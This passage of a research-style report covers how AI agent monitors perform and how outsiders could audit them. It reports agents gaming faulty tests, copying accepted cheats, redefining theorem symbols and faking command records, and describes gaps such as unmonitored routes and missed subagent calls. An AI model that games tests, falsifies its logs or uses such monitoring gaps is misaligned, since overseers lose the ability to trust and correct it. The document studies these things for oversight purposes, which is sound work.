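Results also varied by type of misconduct:

- Monitors found safety and permission violations, such as insecure code, easiest to detect. Asking them to quote evidence reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms.
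- They often missed sycophancy and bias, as when a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. False alarms were rare, and asking for evidence helped little.
- For specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task, both kinds of error were moderate on average but varied widely between monitors.

An agent that writes code may therefore face a much higher chance of detection than one that gives advice.

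Extra training can widen the gap. When Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of insecure code, its miss rate for that violation fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. When they trained it on every type of example, it still missed 70% of specification gaming. Developers can collect obvious violations more easily than subtle ones, so a monitor trained on what is available could become stricter about obvious violations and more lenient about subtle ones.

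Like other fixed test sets, AutoMonitor-Bench does not show how a monitor treats actions it has just taken. Its examples of gaming also come from prompts designed to encourage gaming, and misconduct by agents doing real work may be harder to recognise.

### Languages and dialects

Safety classifiers, which flag harmful text, also perform unevenly across languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. The table gives results for two of them, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard. Misses are unflagged hateful sentences that contain no slurs or insults. False alarms are flagged sentences that resemble hate but are harmless, such as a reply that quotes an abusive remark to condemn it.

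| Language | Qwen3Guard misses | Qwen3Guard false alarms | PolyGuard misses | PolyGuard false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

Both systems raised the fewest false alarms in Hindi but also missed the most hate in that language, so someone who checked only false alarms would wrongly think that Hindi speakers got the best treatment. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard missed 15% of the English cases and 50% of the Arabic ones. The larger 8B version missed fewer English cases but more Arabic ones.

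Small samples can exaggerate such gaps. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and was tested on 100 cases per language, the best and worst results would differ by about nine points on average through chance alone. Qwen3Guard's 68.6-point gap in miss rates is far larger than the 23.5 points that chance would produce with the researchers' test cases. But Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were designed to check requests to AI models, not to moderate hate speech. All three researchers also have ties to a company that sells systems of the kind they favour.

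Dialects of one language can produce similar gaps. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used an AI model to rewrite prompts for image generators in five non-standard dialects of English. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation tool caught slightly less of the harmful content in African American and Jamaican English. The AI-written versions may exaggerate features that real speakers use less often. Random typos did not have the same effect, so the filters were reacting to more than unfamiliar spelling.

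*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for monitoring AI systems. It tested whether models could tell if an AI assistant had followed a written policy, and scored them using F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. One 20-billion-parameter monitor scored 97 in English. Across ten African languages, it averaged 85 when only the conversation was in the African language and 78 when the policy was too. The score of another model, PolyGuard, did not fall, but it was only 58 in English. Machine translation produced the African-language versions, so translation errors may account for some of the decline.

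Safeguards do not always work best in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that 22 of 61 model configurations gave more unsafe answers in English than in languages with little training data. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that two models' safeguards in other languages stayed within about 10% to 15% of their English results. Both studies tested how models answer requests, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in a language may still be a poor monitor in that language.

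None of these tests used long transcripts of agents at work. An agent that writes code for an Arabic-speaking customer probably issues much the same commands as one working in English, so the gap there may be small. It could be much larger for an agent that answers customers' messages in Arabic.

### What one accepted cheat can do

A missed violation can do more damage when other agents learn from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They were instructed to report such a fault and forbidden to write code just to satisfy the test.

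Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of everyone's code. Software marked any code in the record that passed the tests as "accepted", so a successful cheat got official approval despite breaking the rule. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of that difference may be because some problems were easier to cheat on for both the first agent and its teammates. But the effect remained when Vaid controlled what went into the record. Adding a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was high because the agents were told that code passing the tests would be accepted, which itself encouraged cheating. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

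A note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Approval was therefore only part of the cause, because agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that honest code always failed. When an honest teammate warned agents before approval, 20% still cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came after approval.

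Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Agents could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results suggest that a monitor's leniency towards one agent can change how others behave, but do not show how often this happens in deployed systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that penalized honest work. No experiment compared uniform monitoring with uneven monitoring.

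Cheating did not always carry over to new work either. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that attempted a second problem followed the rule.

Cheating can also spread without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a simulation in which an agent learned to redefine a theorem's symbols so that the theorem became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick and copied it.

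It is harder to tell whether exposure causes cheating outside the laboratory. In one incident, agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

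## How an outsider could audit the monitoring of AI agents

To test whether a developer monitors AI agents evenly, an outside auditor has to find out how many runs took place, which ones the monitor read, what it missed, whether it judges identical conduct the same way, and what happened after each flag. METR's three-week test at Anthropic in early 2026 covered part of this, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR's account does not mention any check on how staff handled the flags.

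### Counting every run

To calculate the share of agent runs that were monitored, an auditor needs the total number of runs, but the monitor's own log shows only the runs it monitored. The total must come from records that would exist even if the monitor had failed. Billing records cover work that customers paid for, while compute logs, which record the use of chips, also include unpaid internal work.

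METR's test shows why the auditor should not take the total from the monitoring system, whose log omits any traffic the monitor never received. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made it much less likely to monitor that traffic. The system also missed all calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of a task.

Charnock and colleagues cite METR's finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal compute, so some compute logs may be incomplete. A log may also show that chips were busy without showing whether agents were using them. An auditor can still use the log to put an upper limit on the activity of unknown agents. If the chips processed 100 billion tokens and known work accounts for 97 billion, unknown agents can have used at most 3% of the tokens.

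The auditor also has to check that each transcript is complete. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because the agents' working environments had reset or shut down early. The auditor could find such gaps by comparing the length of each transcript with the number of tokens in the compute log. About 7% of the transcripts also showed signs of techniques that agents used to fake the record of their commands. Comparing lengths would not reveal false entries, so the auditor also needs logs from the systems on which the agents acted.

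### Coverage by model, route, customer and task

With a reliable total, the auditor can match each run to the monitor's log and calculate coverage for each model, route, type of customer and type of task. The combinations matter as well, because a gap can disappear in every simple breakdown. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of runs and the share monitored:

| | Coding tool | Programming interface | Both routes |
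|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50,000 (100%) | 24,000 (100%) | 74,000 (100%) |
| Newer model | 24,000 (100%) | 2,000 (0%) | 26,000 (92%) |
| Both models | 74,000 (100%) | 26,000 (92%) | 100,000 (98%) |

No model or route has coverage below 92%, but nobody monitors the newer model when it runs through the programming interface.

Five models, six routes, ten types of customer and ten types of task would make 3,000 combinations, many with hardly any runs, so an auditor could start with the agents that can do the most damage. Charnock and colleagues suggest looking at agents with access to sensitive data, production systems, training infrastructure or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also want evaluators to check which monitor reads which traffic, because developers often use cheap monitors for most of it and save the better ones for work they consider risky.

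### Reading a random sample of unflagged runs

The auditor can estimate how many problems the monitor read but failed to flag by reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs, much as the IRS uses random audits to estimate underreporting. Coverage does not measure these misses.

Suppose the auditor reviews 3,000 such runs and finds no violations. If a share p of all unflagged runs contains a violation, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)^3,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%:

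(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. When a sample contains no violations, dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this upper limit.

A rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 violations in 10 million unflagged runs. It may also be high compared with the rate at which the monitor catches violations. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. If a monitor flags 0.15% of runs and a tenth of its flags are correct, it catches violations in 0.015% of runs, but it could miss violations in up to another 0.1%. The clean sample would be consistent with a monitor that catches only 13% of violations (0.015 / 0.115).

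To show that this monitor catches at least 90% of violations, the auditor would need to review about 180,000 unflagged runs and find no violations. Sampling risky runs more heavily, and weighting the results to correct for this, could reduce the number.

The sample also has to include enough runs from each route. If a route carries 1% of all runs, a simple random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 from it. Finding no violations in 30 runs shows only that the violation rate on that route is below about 10%.

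These limits assume that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, the limit implied by 3,000 clean runs doubles to about 0.2%. The auditor can measure what share reviewers recognise by secretly adding transcripts with known violations.

AI models would have to do much of the transcript reading. The auditor should use different models from those in the developer's monitor, because the same models might miss the same things. METR's Hugging Face investigation cost roughly $300 per transcript in AI use. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $900,000, though most everyday runs are probably much shorter.

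### Matched test transcripts

Random samples show how the monitor performs on real work, but the work differs between routes. Matched tests remove that difference. The auditor prepares transcripts with known violations and submits each in versions that differ in only one respect, such as the route, the type of account or the model named as the agent. One version could present the action as the monitor's own, since Khullar and colleagues found that models judge actions more leniently when these are presented as their own.

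Suppose the monitor catches 180 of 200 test cases on one route and 150 of 200 on another. The rates are 90% and 75%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for the gap is:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.073

The true gap is therefore probably between about 8 and 22 points. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap this large.

The formula treats the two sets of cases as unrelated. If the auditor submits the same 200 cases on both routes, the result can be more precise, because differences in difficulty cancel out. For example, if the second route caught nothing that the first missed, the interval would narrow to about 10 to 20 points.

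An auditor who makes 20 such comparisons should expect about one to look significant by chance, so it is best to choose the main comparisons in advance. The test set also needs innocent transcripts, because a monitor might catch more on one route simply by flagging more of everything there.

The tests should pass through the whole monitoring system. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. To test an activation probe, the auditor needs an agent to carry out the test task while the probe is running.

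### What follows a flag

Automated systems make most of the decisions about a flag before any person sees it. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Before this review, software filters the flags and AI models summarise them. Charnock and colleagues add that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review, and sometimes changes the filters without measuring how many real violations the new filters discard.

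An auditor could collect the cases that people reviewed, along with a random sample of those the filters discarded, and remove anything that identifies the route or customer. Independent reviewers would then grade how serious each case was. Among cases with the same grade, the auditor could compare how often a person saw the flag, how long that took and whether anyone stopped the agent or corrected the model.

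Comparing hit rates alone would not be enough, for the same reasons that the outcome test was unreliable for the DWP's model. The samples would also be small. Fifty reviews a week make 2,600 a year, and if these are spread evenly over ten routes, each route has only 260 cases in total across all levels of seriousness.

### What each level of access can show

How much of this an auditor can do depends on what the developer opens up.

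| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Compare published rates, if developers define them alike | Whatever the developer left out |
| Queries to the model | Send matched requests and compare visible responses | Silent flags and coverage |
| Selected records | Calculate coverage, sample runs and follow flags | Runs missing from the records |
| Full inside access | Test the live monitor, question staff and trace unexplained compute | Sophisticated deception |

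Public reports are a poor basis for comparison because, as Pistillo and colleagues observe, developers disclose information voluntarily and choose their own measures. OpenAI's 99.9% figure, for example, covered only internal coding.

*Black-box* access means an auditor can send queries to a system and see its answers, but nothing else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this, because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. That argument is good when the system is a filter that visibly blocks some requests. It is much weaker for a monitor that reads transcripts after the agent has acted, because an auditor who provokes a violation can see what the agent did but can't see whether the monitor flagged it.

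*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) recommends two kinds of access beyond black-box access: white-box access to a model's weights and activations, and outside-the-box access to documents, data and details of how the developer uses the model. Outside-the-box access is probably more valuable for auditing the monitoring of agents, because coverage depends on how the developer routes traffic as well as on the monitor's weights.

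Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust:

- Level 1 takes a few weeks to a few months and relies mainly on queries and the company's own statements. They roughly estimate its cost at $300,000 to $600,000.
- Level 2 takes months, costs $1 million or more, and includes staff interviews and records of how the company allocates compute. It can reveal gaps between policy and practice, but not systems that the company conceals.
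- Level 3 lasts for years and gives auditors authority to examine anything, with cryptographic evidence that the compute records are genuine.
- Level 4 adds tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware, and aims to detect even fairly small hidden jobs.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that only the first two levels were achievable in the near term. An auditor at level 2 could calculate coverage from the compute records, but would have to assume they were complete. Counting the runs is therefore the hardest part of the audit to do without trusting the developer.

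Full inside access is becoming more likely. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months, because developers keep changing their monitoring and findings soon go out of date.

### Proving that one rule applied to every case

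Cryptography can replace some of the trust. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how an organisation can prove that it followed a rule without publishing it. The goal is procedural regularity, which means making decisions under an announced set of rules and applying them consistently.

The main tool is the cryptographic commitment. A developer could calculate a short code from a secret key and the file that contains its monitor's instructions and threshold, then publish the code without revealing anything about the file. If the developer later gives an auditor the file and the key, the auditor can recalculate the code and confirm that the file is the original. The developer cannot substitute another file, because finding one that matches the code is practically impossible.

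For each run, the developer would publish separate commitments to the monitoring rule, the transcript and the decision. It would also publish a zero-knowledge proof that the rule, applied to this transcript, produces this decision. The proof would reveal nothing else. If the commitment to the rule is the same for all runs, anyone can see that the developer applied the same rule to all of them.

Such a proof can also show some kinds of equal treatment. Kroll and colleagues mention proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. A developer could prove that a flagging decision would have been the same for a different type of account. But this would miss proxies for account type, just as the Rotterdam test that changed one entry in a file would miss proxies for that entry.

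Procedural regularity does not make a rule fair. A rule that exempts the largest customers would satisfy it if the developer applied the rule every time. The proofs also cover only decisions made by software, so a human reviewer could still treat two identical flags differently.

The proofs also do not show that every case entered the system. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in their design for the US diversity visa lottery, which awards residence permits at random. They can prove that the draw was fair, but proving that the entries match the real applicants is harder, since an official could add invented ones. With AI agents, the greater danger is that runs are missing, so the auditor would still have to compare the number of commitments with the compute logs.

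Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. They would probably be inefficient for a large AI model that reads million-token transcripts. Commitments without the proofs require much less computation, and they could protect the random sample. The developer would first commit to a complete list of runs, and the auditor would then choose from it using a random number generated in public, as in a state lottery. The developer could not remove an embarrassing run after learning that it was in the sample.

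### The evidence problem in *United States v. Armstrong*

Someone who suspects selective enforcement usually needs records of how the enforcer treated others, and the enforcer holds those records. The law can make this problem worse, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) shows.

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged several Black men with selling crack cocaine. The defendants argued that the government had selected them because of their race, and asked for its records. Their main evidence was a list of 24 similar drug cases that the public defender's office had closed in 1991, all with Black defendants.

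The trial court ordered the government to list its comparable cases from the previous three years, give the defendants' races and explain how it chose whom to prosecute. The government refused, and the court dismissed the charges. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the defendants could get the records only after offering some evidence that the government could have prosecuted similar people of other races but had not, which the list of 24 did not provide.

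The Court set a demanding standard because collecting the records would take up prosecutors' time and might reveal their strategy, and because courts generally presume that prosecutors act lawfully. It also said the standard was not impossible to meet, since the defendants could have looked for people of other races whom California had prosecuted but federal prosecutors had not, even though federal officers knew about them.

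But most of what federal officers know is in federal files. The Court's own example of a successful claim, from the 1880s, involved much more visible decisions. San Francisco had refused permits to 200 Chinese laundry operators and granted them to 80 others in similar conditions. Both groups left a record by applying, but drug dealers whom prosecutors ignore leave no such record.

The Court also rejected the lower court's assumption that people of all races commit all types of crime, noting that more than 90% of people sentenced for trafficking crack in 1994 were Black. Those figures have the selective labels problem because they count only people whom the government prosecuted and convicted, and the defendants were challenging how the government chose whom to prosecute.

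The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same requirement in *United States v. Bass* (2002), a death penalty case in which it overturned an order for records.

A customer who thinks a developer flags their agents unusually often is in much the same position as the defendants in *Armstrong*, because only the developer can see the other customers' flags. *Armstrong* concerns criminal prosecutions and does not govern how a company monitors AI agents, but it shows why a right to audit would be of little use if someone had to prove a disparity first. Charnock and colleagues propose instead that evaluators get what they ask for unless the developer explains a specific reason for refusing.

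### What the law lets outsiders see

AI laws in 2026 give the public little direct access to monitoring records. The most relevant is California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They are useful for state oversight, but they don't let a researcher or customer calculate coverage.

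In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The laws in California and New York contain no comparable duty (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement does not start until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

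Even then, the auditors will check compliance with the law, which requires each developer to publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer doesn't commit in its framework to monitoring a certain amount of agent activity, the auditors may have no coverage figure to check. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a customer who suspects uneven monitoring cannot sue under it.

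The audits may also never begin. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws.

A code of practice under the European Union's AI Act commits the developers that sign it to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. But an evaluator can test a model thoroughly without looking at the developer's monitoring logs.

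Outsiders may be able to use freedom of information laws to get records from public bodies that use AI agents. Rotterdam released its model's code after a freedom of information request. But private suppliers often hold the records, so the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* suggests that governments make data-sharing a condition of their contracts. A city buying AI agents could ask for coverage and flag rates before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power.

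Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set common measures for developers to report. Their proposal concerns AI research inside the companies. Applying similar measures to customer routes would make selective monitoring easier to detect.

### Privacy, secrecy and gaming

Privacy is a serious objection to reading transcripts, but a much weaker one to the rest of the audit. Coverage rates require only counts, and matched tests can use invented material. A sample of 3,000 from a million runs would expose 0.3% of them, and the auditor could read them at the developer's premises and on its computers. Charnock and colleagues point to research centres for health data, where staff check everything before it leaves. For customers whose contracts forbid storage, the auditor would have to rely on counts and live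 tests, so the miss rate on that route would be less certain.

Developers also worry about trade secrets and lawsuits. Inspectors could overhear plans that would help a competitor, and a court could order them to hand over their findings, as one did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. Vetting, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an inspector can join a competitor would reduce the risk to trade secrets. The legal risk is harder to remove. As long as audits are voluntary, a developer that allows one may look worse than one that refuses, which is a good argument for making audits compulsory.

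The developer should not be able to use secrecy to remove unfavorable findings from the audit report. Charnock and colleagues propose letting the developer redact sensitive details, while the auditor controls the rest of the report and states whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

The best reason to keep some audit results private is that people could use them to evade monitoring. Kroll and colleagues accept that the rules for choosing tax audits or airport searches may need to be partly secret. Someone who knows that a developer monitors only 60% of the runs on a certain route could use that route for an attack. Publishing only broad categories, after the developer has fixed any gaps, would reduce this risk. Test cases and exact thresholds should stay secret for longer.

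The developer can also game an audit by adjusting its monitor to known test cases or watching agents more closely during an announced visit. Secret tests, unannounced visits and sampling from earlier months make this harder. A developer could still run its monitor over old transcripts before the auditor arrived and present the results as original. If it had to publish a cryptographic commitment to its monitoring log every day, the auditor could tell if it had changed the log afterward.
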